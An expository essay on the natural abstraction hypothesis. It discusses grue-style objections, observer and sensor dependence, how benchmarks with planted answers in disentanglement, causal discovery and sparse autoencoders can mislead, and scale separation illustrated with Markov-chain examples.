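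It is hard to establish by logic alone that "white if and only if long-necked" is a contrived property built out of the real ones, though that is the obvious response. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in 1955. He fixed a future time t and called a thing "grue" if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but emeralds first examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue.

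The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the term is artificial, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. The two-particle example has the same symmetry, since the centre and separation are simple formulas in the positions, and vice versa.

Both results show that a preference among descriptions has to come from outside the bare logic, not that all descriptions are equally good. Watanabe's count assumes that every property has the same weight, and no actual learner works that way. A network with limited memory draws some distinctions more easily than others, and an instrument can detect green without a clock. The natural abstraction hypothesis can be read as the claim that the physical world supplies much of the preference among descriptions, but in a toy world any preference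 the world supplies comes from its builder.

### What the learner can sense

Choosing a learner's sensors is another way of choosing its variables. *Abstractions are not Natural* asks the reader to imagine two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and the other with an otherwise identical black-and-white one. If only the first forms the concept "blue", the difference comes from the cameras rather than from the world or the concept. The essay's author generalises this by challenging readers to name any abstraction, and offers to describe a system that would lack it because its sensors, goals or memory were different.

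For goals, the essay uses its toy game, in which an agent moves a cursor around a 6 by 6 board and flips squares between black and white. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A second scores points for a white outer rim and a black 4 by 4 centre. According to the essay, the first should learn "top half" and the second "outer rim". Ten of the 18 squares in each half lie on the rim, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim, and neither agent has any use for the other's concept.

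This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The board starts in a random state, and if each square is set independently, no square carries information about any other. The squares then have no natural latent for the agents to converge on, and both concepts come entirely from the scoring rules. The camera example raises a harder issue, because colour is plausibly a natural latent over the patches of a painted surface, yet the black-and-white system still misses it.

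The essay suggests that the hypothesis may hold only for systems with similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, which would bring it close to the empty claim that identical systems think alike. Wentworth rejected most of these conditions. In his view, the environments must be mostly the same, but goals and constraints may differ as long as they reward general-purpose ability, and if such systems did not converge, that would count against the hypothesis. Different sensors make convergence harder but don't prevent it. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

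This reply is persuasive for people, who could build radio receivers, but much less so for a learner in a toy world. A network trained on black-and-white pictures cannot build a colour camera unless the world's builder has provided the parts and the freedom to assemble them. So in most simulated tests the sensors set a fixed limit on what the learner can find.

In a published conversation with Wentworth, another researcher suggested that the pressure of a gas is a natural abstraction only for creatures who care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the position of one particular particle would have no use for it. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly everything about the gas now that helps predict its state somewhat later, including the particle's position. Someone who wants to predict that position can therefore do no better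 than to use the same three quantities. No summary helps predict finer details, such as the position's tenth significant digit, so there is nothing to abstract at that level.

The researcher was not satisfied and asked why someone who cares about one particle should track the pressure, which gives almost no information about where that particle is. Wentworth answered that observers cannot freely choose which large-scale states to track. Their instruments determine which states they can tell apart, and chaos makes everything else about the gas useless for prediction unless the instruments are extraordinarily precise.

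The researcher then concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since an observer with different senses could have different summaries. Wentworth agreed, but they still disagreed about how much this dependence matters in practice. Wentworth argued that many goals resemble a board game whose players learn the winning conditions only late in play. Such players benefit from gathering resources and keeping track of whatever might turn out to matter, and they can eventually learn almost any natural abstraction when they need it. The researcher found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument, and so far there isn't one.

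Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, defend a position between the two. A macrostate is a large-scale state, such as a given pressure and temperature, that many microscopic arrangements share. They argue that macrostates are partly subjective, because they must fit what an observer can measure, and partly objective, because they must predict their own future. Their procedure starts from a set of observables and refines the grouping of microscopic arrangements until the present macrostate predicts the next one as well as the whole history could.

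A pendulum on video is an example. Its position in one frame is not enough to predict the next frame, since the bob could be swinging either way. An observer who compares successive frames can work out the direction and speed of motion, and adding these to the position makes prediction possible. The pendulum's physics makes speed necessary for prediction, even though the camera never recorded it directly.

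The choice of observed variables matters, but less than the camera example suggests, because a learner can infer variables it does not sense directly if they leave traces over time. Shalizi and Moore show that the partition is unique for a given set of observables, so two observers with the same instruments should reach the same macrostates. Their result does not guarantee agreement between observers with different instruments. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem imposes the same condition by requiring observers to break up the observations in the same way.

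### How far the replies go

Wentworth's main reply to the partition objection is that the physical world is already divided into parts. Influences travel from place to place, so the obvious parts are regions of space and stretches of time. It makes no sense to use variables that blend the states of five distant patches, and an animal's senses don't deliver such blends either. Theorists may still describe each patch however they like, but this freedom is harmless because x₁ carries the same amount of information about x₂ whether it is recorded in metres, in feet or as its cube.

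This answers Goodman and Watanabe reasonably well for creatures with bodies. An eye in one place can see x₁ without x₂, but measuring the centre of mass requires access to both. This is a good reason to prefer the positions if the two particles are metres apart. That reason doesn't apply to two atoms in one molecule, because hardly any observer encounters them separately.

One of the three critics remained sceptical, pointing out that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it. The critic also noted that harmless local changes can add up to a global one. Suppose 1,024 particles stand in a line, and someone replaces each neighbouring pair by its average and difference, then does the same to the averages, and so on. Each step combines only two variables, but after ten rounds one of the variables is the centre of mass of the whole line.

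A theorist also cannot read the partition off the dynamics by choosing the variables that interact least, because those variables need not describe separate objects or regions of space. Suppose two equal masses m on a frictionless track are joined by a spring of stiffness k and natural length L. Each mass pulls on the other, so the equation for either position contains both. If we instead use the position of the centre and the separation d, the centre's acceleration is 0 and the separation's is −(2k/m)(d − L), so each evolves independently of the other. In a long chain of masses and springs, the same criterion selects waves that extend along the entire chain. Preferring regions of space is therefore a further assumption. It is well supported for animals and robots, but there is no reason to make it for a network that receives the complete state of a toy world as a list of numbers, because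 the network has no location in that world.

A second reply is to group variables into large chunks, so that the exact boundaries stop mattering. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If every roll is its own part, the theorem's error bound is poor, because it grows with the number of parts. If the first 500 rolls are one part and the last 500 another, each part gives a good estimate of the bias and the bound should be much tighter. Almost any other split into two large groups would work equally well.

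Chunking can even undo the effect of some changes of coordinates. In the altered World A, where the right row records matches, a theorist could split the columns into the first 12 and the last 13. Each column still determines two noisy copies of the planted bit, and the columns are independent given the bit. The bit is therefore an almost perfect natural latent again, even though the builder's change is still in place.

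But chunking fails when a change of variables mixes all of them. Suppose 50 particles share a sign, and the builder describes them by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The sign cancels out of every distance, as it did with two particles, so only the centre contains it. Under any grouping of these variables, only one group reveals the sign. Checking a candidate under many groupings is a useful test, but it shows robustness only to the groupings tried.

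One reader of the pressure conversation replied that although maps depend on observers, the territory still limits which maps are useful. People could define the centre of the United States as the point with half the population on either side of it. That point would be well defined, but almost nothing depends on it, so minds trying to predict the world would mostly ignore it. Pressure is different because many things respond to it.

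This seems right, but it supports less than the hypothesis claims. The researcher in the conversation answered that a territory could constrain its maps and still allow two good ones that do not translate into each other. Whether ours does depends on its particular physics. Some freedom in choosing variables is plainly harmless. In an ideal gas, any two of pressure, temperature and density determine the third, so observers who track different pairs have the same information. The two masses on a spring are a harder case. Positions and centre-of-mass coordinates are both standard in physics and carry the same total information, yet observers who use them can disagree about whether their two variables have anything in common.

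## What benchmarks with known answers have shown

Machine-learning researchers have for years scored learning algorithms against answers built into the test data, mostly without being interested in whether those answers were natural. Three fields have done this on a large scale. One tries to recover the factors behind synthetic images, another looks for the causes and effects behind simulated measurements, and the third looks for features planted in imitation neural-network activity. The builders' choices affected the results in all three, often in ways the builders had not foreseen.

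### Factors behind synthetic images

The image set dSprites contains small pictures of a single flat shape. A program drew all 737,280 combinations of 3 shapes (square, ellipse or heart), 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Researchers use dSprites and similar sets to test methods for disentanglement, which means learning, from the pictures alone, an internal code in which each number tracks one factor, such as size or horizontal position, and nothing else.

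Most of these methods are versions of the variational autoencoder, which trains two networks together. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and the decoder learns to redraw the picture from that list. A penalty discourages the encoder from passing on more information than the decoder needs. The β-VAE, a common version, multiplies that penalty by a constant, β.

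The builders of these sets vary the factors independently, so it seemed reasonable that a method which pushed its numbers to be independent would end up with the builders' factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. The simplest case uses two Gaussian factors. Suppose a builder draws a horizontal position z₁ and a size z₂ independently, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and renders the picture. Now define

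u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u₁ and u₂ also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this means they are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A plot of many (z₁, z₂) points is a round cloud, and switching to u₁ and u₂ only rotates and flips the cloud, so it looks the same.

A second builder could draw u₁ and u₂ first, convert them to a position and a size, and render the same pictures with the same frequencies. That builder's answer key would list u₁ and u₂ as the factors. Moving the shape sideways without resizing it changes one number in the first builder's key and both numbers in the second builder's key. A learner that receives only pictures cannot tell which key the experimenter will use, and no code can score perfectly on both.

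The theorem covers any independent factors that vary continuously, not only Gaussian ones. Rotating uniform factors directly would change their distribution. Instead, a rival key can be built by converting each factor to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotating, and converting back. For example, a position at the 80th percentile and a size at the 50th become the Gaussian values 0.84 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.60 and 0.60, which are both at the 72nd percentile. The new factors are again uniform and independent, and a change in either old factor changes both new ones. Almost every angle of rotation gives a different key, so there are infinitely many.

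The factors are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine the hidden variables, even up to harmless relabelling. Statisticians had proved similar results for a related problem in 1999. Locatello and colleagues concluded that a method can succeed only if the learner has built-in biases and the data has matching structure. The two-particle example showed that changing the observed coordinates can destroy a natural latent. Here the observations stay the same and only the answer key changes. Both keys contain the same information, so the theorem on natural latents does not favour either one.

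Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models. They used the same network design for six methods, each run at six penalty strengths with 50 random starting points on each of seven image sets. The random starting point and the penalty strength mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors, even when they carried over settings that had worked on another image set. They also found no evidence that a more disentangled code helped with later tasks. In a longer version with more than 14,000 models, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) added that the standard scores can differ on which models are disentangled.

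This is a poor result for anyone hoping that learners converge, because the models often differed even when they shared a design, a method and a data set. But they differed in how they divided information into separate numbers, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that. The result also shows how an answer key can affect a finding. If researchers train 50 models and report the one that best matches the designated factors, they credit the learner with a match that comes partly from using the key to choose the model.

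Paired pictures can distinguish size from the rotated factor u₁. Suppose each pair shows the same object in two unrelated positions. Either picture determines the size, and the two pictures are independent once the size is known, so size is a natural latent over the pair. The first picture's u₁ is not, because the second picture gives no information about where the object was in the first. Some later methods, such as Ada-GVAE, learn from pairs that share some of their factors. The builder has to decide which factors the pairs share. If they shared position instead of size, position would be the natural latent and size would count as noise. In the physical world, most objects keep their size when they move, so nobody has to arrange this.

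### Changing the factors and changing the pictures

The theorem doesn't explain why the methods sometimes succeed on sets like dSprites. *Disentangling Action Sequences* (Wu and Wang, 2020) investigated this by varying the factors and the pictures separately. The pictures showed an 11 by 5 pixel rectangle at 40 × 40 positions on a 64 by 64 canvas. In the baseline set, the rectangle lay flat and the factors were its horizontal and vertical positions. The second set used polar coordinates (distance and angle) as the factors. The third kept the original factors but tilted the rectangle by 45 degrees. A β-VAE learned the same code on the first two sets and a different one on the third. In all three cases, one number in the code followed movement along the rectangle's long side and another followed movement at right angles to it.

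Pixel counts may explain why. If the rectangle moves one pixel lengthways, 5 pixels turn on and 5 turn off. If it moves one pixel sideways, 11 turn on and 11 turn off. Sideways moves therefore change the picture more, which affects a network trained to redraw pictures, regardless of the builder's labels.

Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, developed this into a general explanation. Because the encoder adds noise, the decoder sometimes reconstructs a different picture whose code is nearby. This adds little error if the two pictures have nearly the same pixels, so training gives similar pictures nearby codes. In the standard image sets, a small change in a factor usually makes a small change in the pixels, so the layout of the codes happens to follow the builder's factors. In dSprites, the average pixel difference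 is 0.058 for changes in horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. Earlier researchers had found that a β-VAE learns the factors in the same order.

Michlo and colleagues then built a dataset designed to remove this coincidence. XYSquares has a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 by 8 pixels, on a 64 by 64 canvas. Each square can be in any of 8 columns and 8 rows, giving 8⁶ = 262,144 pictures. The possible positions never overlap, so a square that moves to any other column turns off 64 pixels and turns on 64 others, whether it moves one column or seven. Pixel differences therefore don't show that column 3 lies between columns 2 and 4. People would name the factors immediately, but both the β-VAE and Ada-GVAE did extremely badly.

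The researchers restored the methods' performance in two ways without changing the factors. They first moved the allowed positions closer together, and scores rose as the spacing shrank. At a spacing of one pixel, a move of one step changes 16 pixels and a move of two steps changes 32, so the pixel differences reflect the order of the positions. They then kept the original pictures and added a blurred comparison to the training objective, which made the measured difference between two squares smaller when they were nearer to each other. This also greatly improved the scores.

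Michlo and colleagues conclude that success on the standard sets is largely accidental. This has good support, at least for methods based on pixel error. They also conclude that ground-truth factors are "ultimately subjective". A builder can describe a colour by its red, green and blue components, by hue, saturation and brightness, or by a list of names, and can split or merge other factors in the same way. But the experiments show only that the methods did not respond to the builder's labels, not that the labels are arbitrary. The position of a red square does not seem arbitrary, since in a film of squares moving one column at a time, the order of the columns would be easy to learn. XYSquares consists of separate pictures, so it lacks that evidence.

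Researchers now treat the theorem as a starting point, and recent work looks more closely at the factors. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) introduced FactoShapes, a generator that draws an object's hue, size and position from continuous ranges instead of a fixed grid. In their main experiment, only hue and size vary across 100,000 pictures.

Hue runs around a circle, from red through green and blue back to red, so no single number can represent it without a jump somewhere. The β-VAE's best number for hue removed 67% of the uncertainty about it, and a second number removed 58%. A linear classifier that used all the numbers still recovered the factors well, scoring 0.95 out of 1. The network had spread the information about hue over two numbers, which is a sensible way to encode a circle but lowers a score based on finding one number per factor.

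Gupta and colleagues' own method, FactoMap, learns a grid of 800 typical pictures arranged on a surface. One of its two coordinates removed 89% of the uncertainty about hue, though for size it did worse than the β-VAE, at 78% against 87%. The researchers supplied the shape of the surface, a truncated cone with hue running around it and size along it. A cylinder, which also lets hue run in a full circle, did worse. They chose a cone because changing an object's hue affects all its pixels, while changing its size affects only its edge, so hue matters relatively more in larger objects. Two factors that the builder draws independently can therefore still be entangled in the pictures. The researchers helped the learner by matching the surface to this structure, which gave it part of the answer.

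dSprites labels its 40 orientations as one factor, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Several labels therefore belong to the same picture of those shapes, and no learner could recover which one the builder had used. Gupta and colleagues found that their β-VAE recovered orientation worst of all the factors. They suggest this symmetry as a reason but did not test it. Another possible reason is that changing the orientation changes the pixels only slightly.

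### Arrows recovered from simulated measurements

Causal discovery is the task of working out what causes what from a table of measurements, and nobody disputes which factors are the right ones. The builder of a benchmark draws a random directed acyclic graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow gets a random weight, and a program computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The method being tested must recover the arrows from the resulting table.

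Some methods that search for the graph by gradual numerical adjustment, including two called NOTEARS and GOLEM, did remarkably well on such tests. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to a regularity that the builders had created without meaning to. It appears with only two variables, where A causes B with weight w:

A = N_A and B = wA + N_B

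N_A and N_B are independent noise terms. The variance of B is w²Var(N_A) + Var(N_B), so B varies more than A whenever

Var(N_B) > (1 − w²) Var(N_A)

This always holds when |w| is at least 1, and often when it is smaller. For example, with w = 0.8 and noise variances of 1, A has variance 1 and B has variance 1.64.

NOTEARS chooses the arrows that leave the smallest total squared error. With the correct arrow, from A to B, the error is A's variance of 1 plus B's noise variance of 1, for a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, the error is B's variance of 1.64 plus the 0.61 of A's variance that B does not explain, for a total of 2.25. The method therefore picks the correct arrow. But recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100. The totals become 101 for the correct arrow and about 62.6 for the reversed one, so the method picks the wrong direction. If the noise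 is Gaussian, both arrows fit the data equally well in every respect that does not depend on units.

Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability to measure how common the pattern is. It is the fraction of directed paths in the graph that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they started from, with ties counting as half. For example, if X causes Y, Y causes Z, and their variances are 1, 3 and 2, then variance is higher at the end of the paths from X to Y and from X to Z but lower at the end of the path from Y to Z, so the varsortability is 2/3. Sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order when varsortability is 1 and does no better than chance when it is 0.5.

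Benchmark builders typically drew weights between 0.5 and 2 in size and noise with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of the weights are therefore above 1 in size, which guarantees that the effect has a higher variance than its cause in those pairs. Variance also accumulates along a chain. With weights of 1.5 and noise variance 1, four variables in a row have variances of 1, 3.25, 8.3 and 19.7. Varsortability, which measures how consistently variance rises from cause to effect, averaged above 0.94 in the simulated linear graphs and above 0.71 in common non-linear ones.

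Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude baseline that sorts the variables by variance and uses ordinary sparse regression to decide which earlier variables each one depends on. On the raw benchmark data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they standardised the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation so that all variances were equal, the baseline did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM also did far worse. The units should not affect older methods that use scale-free tests in this way. In a real data set of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, and the methods that did so well on the raw simulated data showed no consistent advantage.

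Something similar had happened in a 2019 competition on climate data at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, where plain regression on raw numbers beat specialised causal methods because the size of a coefficient indicated whether a link existed. Nobody planted the clue in either case. Drawing every weight and noise level independently from the same range produced a strong pattern, though it looks like a neutral choice. The systems the benchmark represents may not have this pattern.

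Standardising the data removes the difference in variances but can leave other clues to the causal order. In a four-variable chain with weights of 1 and noise variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are √(1/2) = 0.71, √(2/3) = 0.82 and √(3/4) = 0.87. Standardising doesn't change these correlations, and their increase from left to right shows which end of the chain came first. Reisach and colleagues found that a rule based on this trend identified the direction better than chance.

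They asked builders to report varsortability and to include the sorting baseline in every comparison. Some builders have since standardised each variable as they generate it, before it feeds into the next one. In the chain above, every correlation between neighbours then stays at 0.71 and the trend disappears. Others test on physical apparatus with a known causal structure, such as a light tunnel. Other patterns may remain after either step, since a builder can only remove the patterns that someone has found.

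### Features planted in synthetic activations

A neural network's activation at one layer is a long list of numbers, and single numbers often have no clear meaning. Many researchers use the working hypothesis that the list is a sum of a few features, each a fixed direction with some strength, drawn from a set with many more features than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover this set. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as possible.

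Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers test feature-finding tools on activations they make themselves. They generate a set of directions, then make each activation by adding up a few of them chosen at random. The tools are built on the assumption that real activations are also sums of a few directions, so these tests can show whether a tool works if that assumption is true, but not whether it is true.

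In a demanding version of this test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and switched on about 20 at a time. They favored the sparse autoencoders by matching their settings to the data, with dictionaries of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a planted feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction. They compared four designs that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active entries. TopK keeps the 20 strongest entries for each activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some activations can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

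| Firing rates of the planted features | Design | Variance explained by the reconstruction | Planted features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK | about 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| Very uneven | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |
| Very uneven | TopK | about 71% | 43% |

The table shows that a tool can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, though researchers had commonly taken good reconstruction as a sign that it had found them. A rough calculation suggests that even untrained, random directions can reconstruct an activation almost as well as BatchTopK did. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation each have a cosine of only about 0.28 with it. Added together, they contribute a length of about 5.6 along the activation, while their remaining parts point in different directions and add up to a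 length of only about 4.3. Suitably scaled, the sum explains 5.6²/(5.6² + 4.3²), or about 63% of the variance, compared with BatchTopK's 67%.

TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the planted features when they fired at equal rates. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter limit. But on activations from a real language model, TopK did no better than versions of TopK with random parts. They describe its success on the planted features as an artefact of the simplified setup. A tool can therefore score almost perfectly on a test with planted answers without showing any advantage on the data the test is meant to represent.

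On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared trained sparse autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. In the strongest of these baselines, the direction of each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, although the part of the network that decides when each entry is active could train freely. With 73,728 entries in 2,304 dimensions, there is effectively no chance that any entry starts close enough to reach a given feature. One AI model wrote a description of each entry, and another used the description to predict when the entry would be active. These predictions were 88% accurate for the restricted version and 90% for the trained one, where guessing would give 50%. In a test of editing specific facts, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

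The trained versions explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at isolating concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. So Korznikov and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the baselines match the trained versions. But the margins were often small enough to make these scores weak evidence that a tool has found a model's real features.

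*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to fire together, and 10,880 of them form family trees, in which a child feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent, "dog", does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for real models are always smaller than the number of features. They scored each entry as a detector for its closest planted feature using F1, which combines the share of the feature's firings that the entry detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The best dictionary design scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information that the dictionaries missed.

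Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound, because a tool that fails when its central assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work where the assumption may be false. As with the easy worlds discussed earlier, failures are more informative than successes. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in real models, such as one design reconstructing best but recovering features badly. The resemblance is encouraging, though they chose the benchmark's scale so that training would behave realistically. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy for a real model, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

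Benchmarks with known answers have been most useful for checking the metrics themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six metrics that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders on real models. Two of them delete a chosen set of dictionary entries and measure the effect on a classifier. When the set was large, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On synthetic activations, where Chanin could compute each autoencoder's true quality, one of the two scores tended to fall as true quality rose. The most reliable metric trains small classifiers on 113 data sets, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of a single design.

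This is the kind of calibration that defenders of designed worlds have in mind, and it found real faults. The audit could not check two of the six metrics, because they need features with meanings in ordinary language and the planted ones have none. For the others, Chanin had to guess how human concepts relate to features. A concept such as "the letter L" might match a single feature, or it might match either of two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. The audit included both kinds of concept, but the right mixture for a real model is unknown.

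### What carries over to tests of naturalness

None of these benchmarks set out to test natural abstractions, but some of their results apply directly to the convergence experiment. On raw simulated data, NOTEARS, GOLEM and a simple greedy search all came close to the true graph because they were using the variances, and they no longer did so when the units changed. An observer who saw only the raw-data results might have taken the agreement between the three as evidence that any good learner would find the graph. Learners that share a loss function can agree for a reason unrelated to the structure the experimenter cares about.

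The baselines used in these benchmarks also apply to simulated worlds. A single unit in an untrained network might add up the 25 noisy copies in one row of World A, each multiplied by a random weight. An observer who knows the weights can guess the planted bit from that unit's output about 80% of the time, averaged over the possible weights. An experimenter who finds the bit in a trained network should therefore check how much more clearly it appears there than in the same network before training.

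Wentworth's test of human-compatibility, whether people recognise an abstraction, is a weaker check than it seemed. Near-random directions in a language model also get sensible descriptions, such as expressions of time or words for kindness, and those descriptions predict the directions' behaviour well. This may be partly because the activations already have structure that many different directions would pick up. If so, a recognisable summary is some evidence about the data but very little about whether the method divided it up in the right way.

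The failures are harder to apply to natural abstractions, because the benchmark builders did not check their answers against mediation and redundancy. A red square in XYSquares has 64 possible positions, which is 6 bits of information. If the picture is split into left and right halves, the half with the square determines its position, but the other half leaves 32 possibilities, or 5 bits of uncertainty. The average is 2.5 bits, so the position is a poor natural latent. If the picture is instead split into odd and even columns of pixels, either part determines the position exactly, and the position is a perfect natural latent. Whether the β-VAE missed a natural abstraction therefore depends on how the picture is split, which nobody specified.

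Causal arrows are less relevant to whether abstractions are natural. If A causes B with some noise, there may be no variable that both of them determine, so a method can reverse the arrow without overlooking a summary. The result of Reisach and colleagues is a warning about how simulated worlds leak information, but it gives no evidence about whether learners find abstractions.

Autoencoders also have a different task from the learners in the hypothesis. An autoencoder must reproduce the picture or activation it receives, and it is penalized for every detail it drops, including details that affect nothing else. A learner in World A has to predict one row from the other, so it has no use for the noise in the row it reads. The image and activation benchmarks never gave their learners that kind of task, so their poor recovery scores are weak evidence against the hypothesis.

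## Whether simulations separate scales more cleanly than reality does

World A, the toy world built from noisy copies of one coin toss, has structure at only two scales, because each random flip affects one cell and the planted bit affects all 50. The pictures in dSprites are almost as bare, with one plain shape on an empty background. A photograph of a wood, by contrast, has leaves on twigs, twigs on branches and branches on trees. Toy worlds may therefore make abstraction easy by leaving out the intermediate scales.

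Scale separation means a wide gap between the scales of fast, small details and those of slow, large features. A gas in a well-insulated box has it, since each molecule collides billions of times a second while the temperature can stay steady for hours. For the temperature to be a natural latent between two moments a minute apart, the molecules' motions must change fast enough that, given the temperature, the earlier motions don't help to predict the later ones (mediation). The temperature must also change slowly enough that the earlier temperature can be inferred from the later moment (redundancy).

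### A chain with two blocks

A Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, allows an exact calculation. In this example, 200 rooms are divided into two blocks of 100, and a walker starts in a random room. At each step the walker switches blocks with probability d, then enters a random room in its current block. The two parts of the system are the walker's first room and its room T steps later.

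The starting block mediates exactly between the two rooms because the walker picks a room afresh at every step, so the first room can affect the later one only through the starting block. The first room also determines the starting block, so the only possible error is in inferring the starting block from the later room.

That reading is wrong if the walker has switched an odd number of times. Let p be the probability of this after some number of steps. After one more step it becomes p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d, which means that each step multiplies the quantity 1 − 2p by 1 − 2d. Since p starts at zero,

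p = (1 − (1 − 2d)^T) / 2

The redundancy error is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "no" with probability p.

| Chance of switching per step, d | Average stay in a block | Chance that the room after 10 steps is in the wrong block | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 9% | 0.44 bits |
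| 0.05 | 20 steps | 33% | 0.91 bits |

The greatest possible error is 1 bit. Over ten steps, the block is a good natural latent at d = 0.001 but hardly one at d = 0.05, though the rooms, the blocks and the designated factor are the same. No other summary could do much better at 0.05, because the two rooms share only 0.09 bits of information. The builder therefore decides whether the block is natural by choosing d.

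The details within a block must also scramble quickly. If a walker who stays in a block changes rooms on only one step in ten, and d = 0.001, the walker is still in the first room after ten steps about 35% of the time. An observer who knows the starting block can then learn another 1.4 bits about the later room by looking at the first room, so mediation fails. The block is natural only if T is much longer than the time the details take to scramble and much shorter than the time the block takes to change.

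### Nested blocks with no gap

The result changes if the builder adds intermediate scales. For example, each of 16 rooms can have an address of four binary digits. At every step, each digit flips independently with its own probability, and the four probabilities are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The slowest digit divides the rooms into two large blocks, the next slowest divides each block in two, and so on. The table gives the uncertainty, in bits, about each digit's original value for an observer who sees only the later room.

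| Digit's chance of flipping per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

After ten steps, the two slowest digits can still be read from the later room, but the fastest cannot. The digit with flip rate 0.01 is about half lost. Including it in a summary adds at least 0.44 bits of redundancy error, while omitting it leaves 0.56 bits of mediation error, because the two rooms still share that much information. The same problem arises with the next slowest digit after 100 steps and with the slowest after 1,000. It is smaller at time spans between these, but it remains. At 30 steps, a summary that keeps only the two slowest digits has about 0.2 bits of each error. If the builder deletes the two middle digits, a summary that keeps only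 the slowest digit has 0.03 bits of redundancy error at 30 steps and about a millionth of a bit of mediation error.

So each time span needs a different summary, and no span in this world is special. Observers who use different spans will disagree, but their disagreement is fairly mild. Someone who plans 1,000 steps ahead keeps the slowest digit, and someone who plans ten steps ahead keeps that digit and others, so the second person can always work out what the first is tracking. This fits a claim that *Natural Abstractions* attributes to Wentworth, that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. It fits less well with the claim that abstractions are roughly discrete. With more digits and closer flip rates, several digits would be partly lost at any time span, and observers who plan slightly different distances ahead would keep slightly different sets of digits.

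### Abstractions that hold only at a finite distance

Wentworth's early mathematical results concerned very long chains. The Telephone Theorem covers information passed along a Markov chain, like a message whispered from player to player in the game of telephone. In Wentworth's summary, the chain either conserves a piece of information perfectly or, in the long run, loses it completely.

Chan, Lang and Jenner object in *Natural Abstractions* that the abstractions people use don't stay relevant at infinite distance. For example, the speed at which a gear turns matters to someone a few feet away, but noise washes out its effects before they reach another galaxy, and the speed will certainly be irrelevant by the heat death of the universe. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would therefore exclude the gear's speed, along with most of what people have words for.

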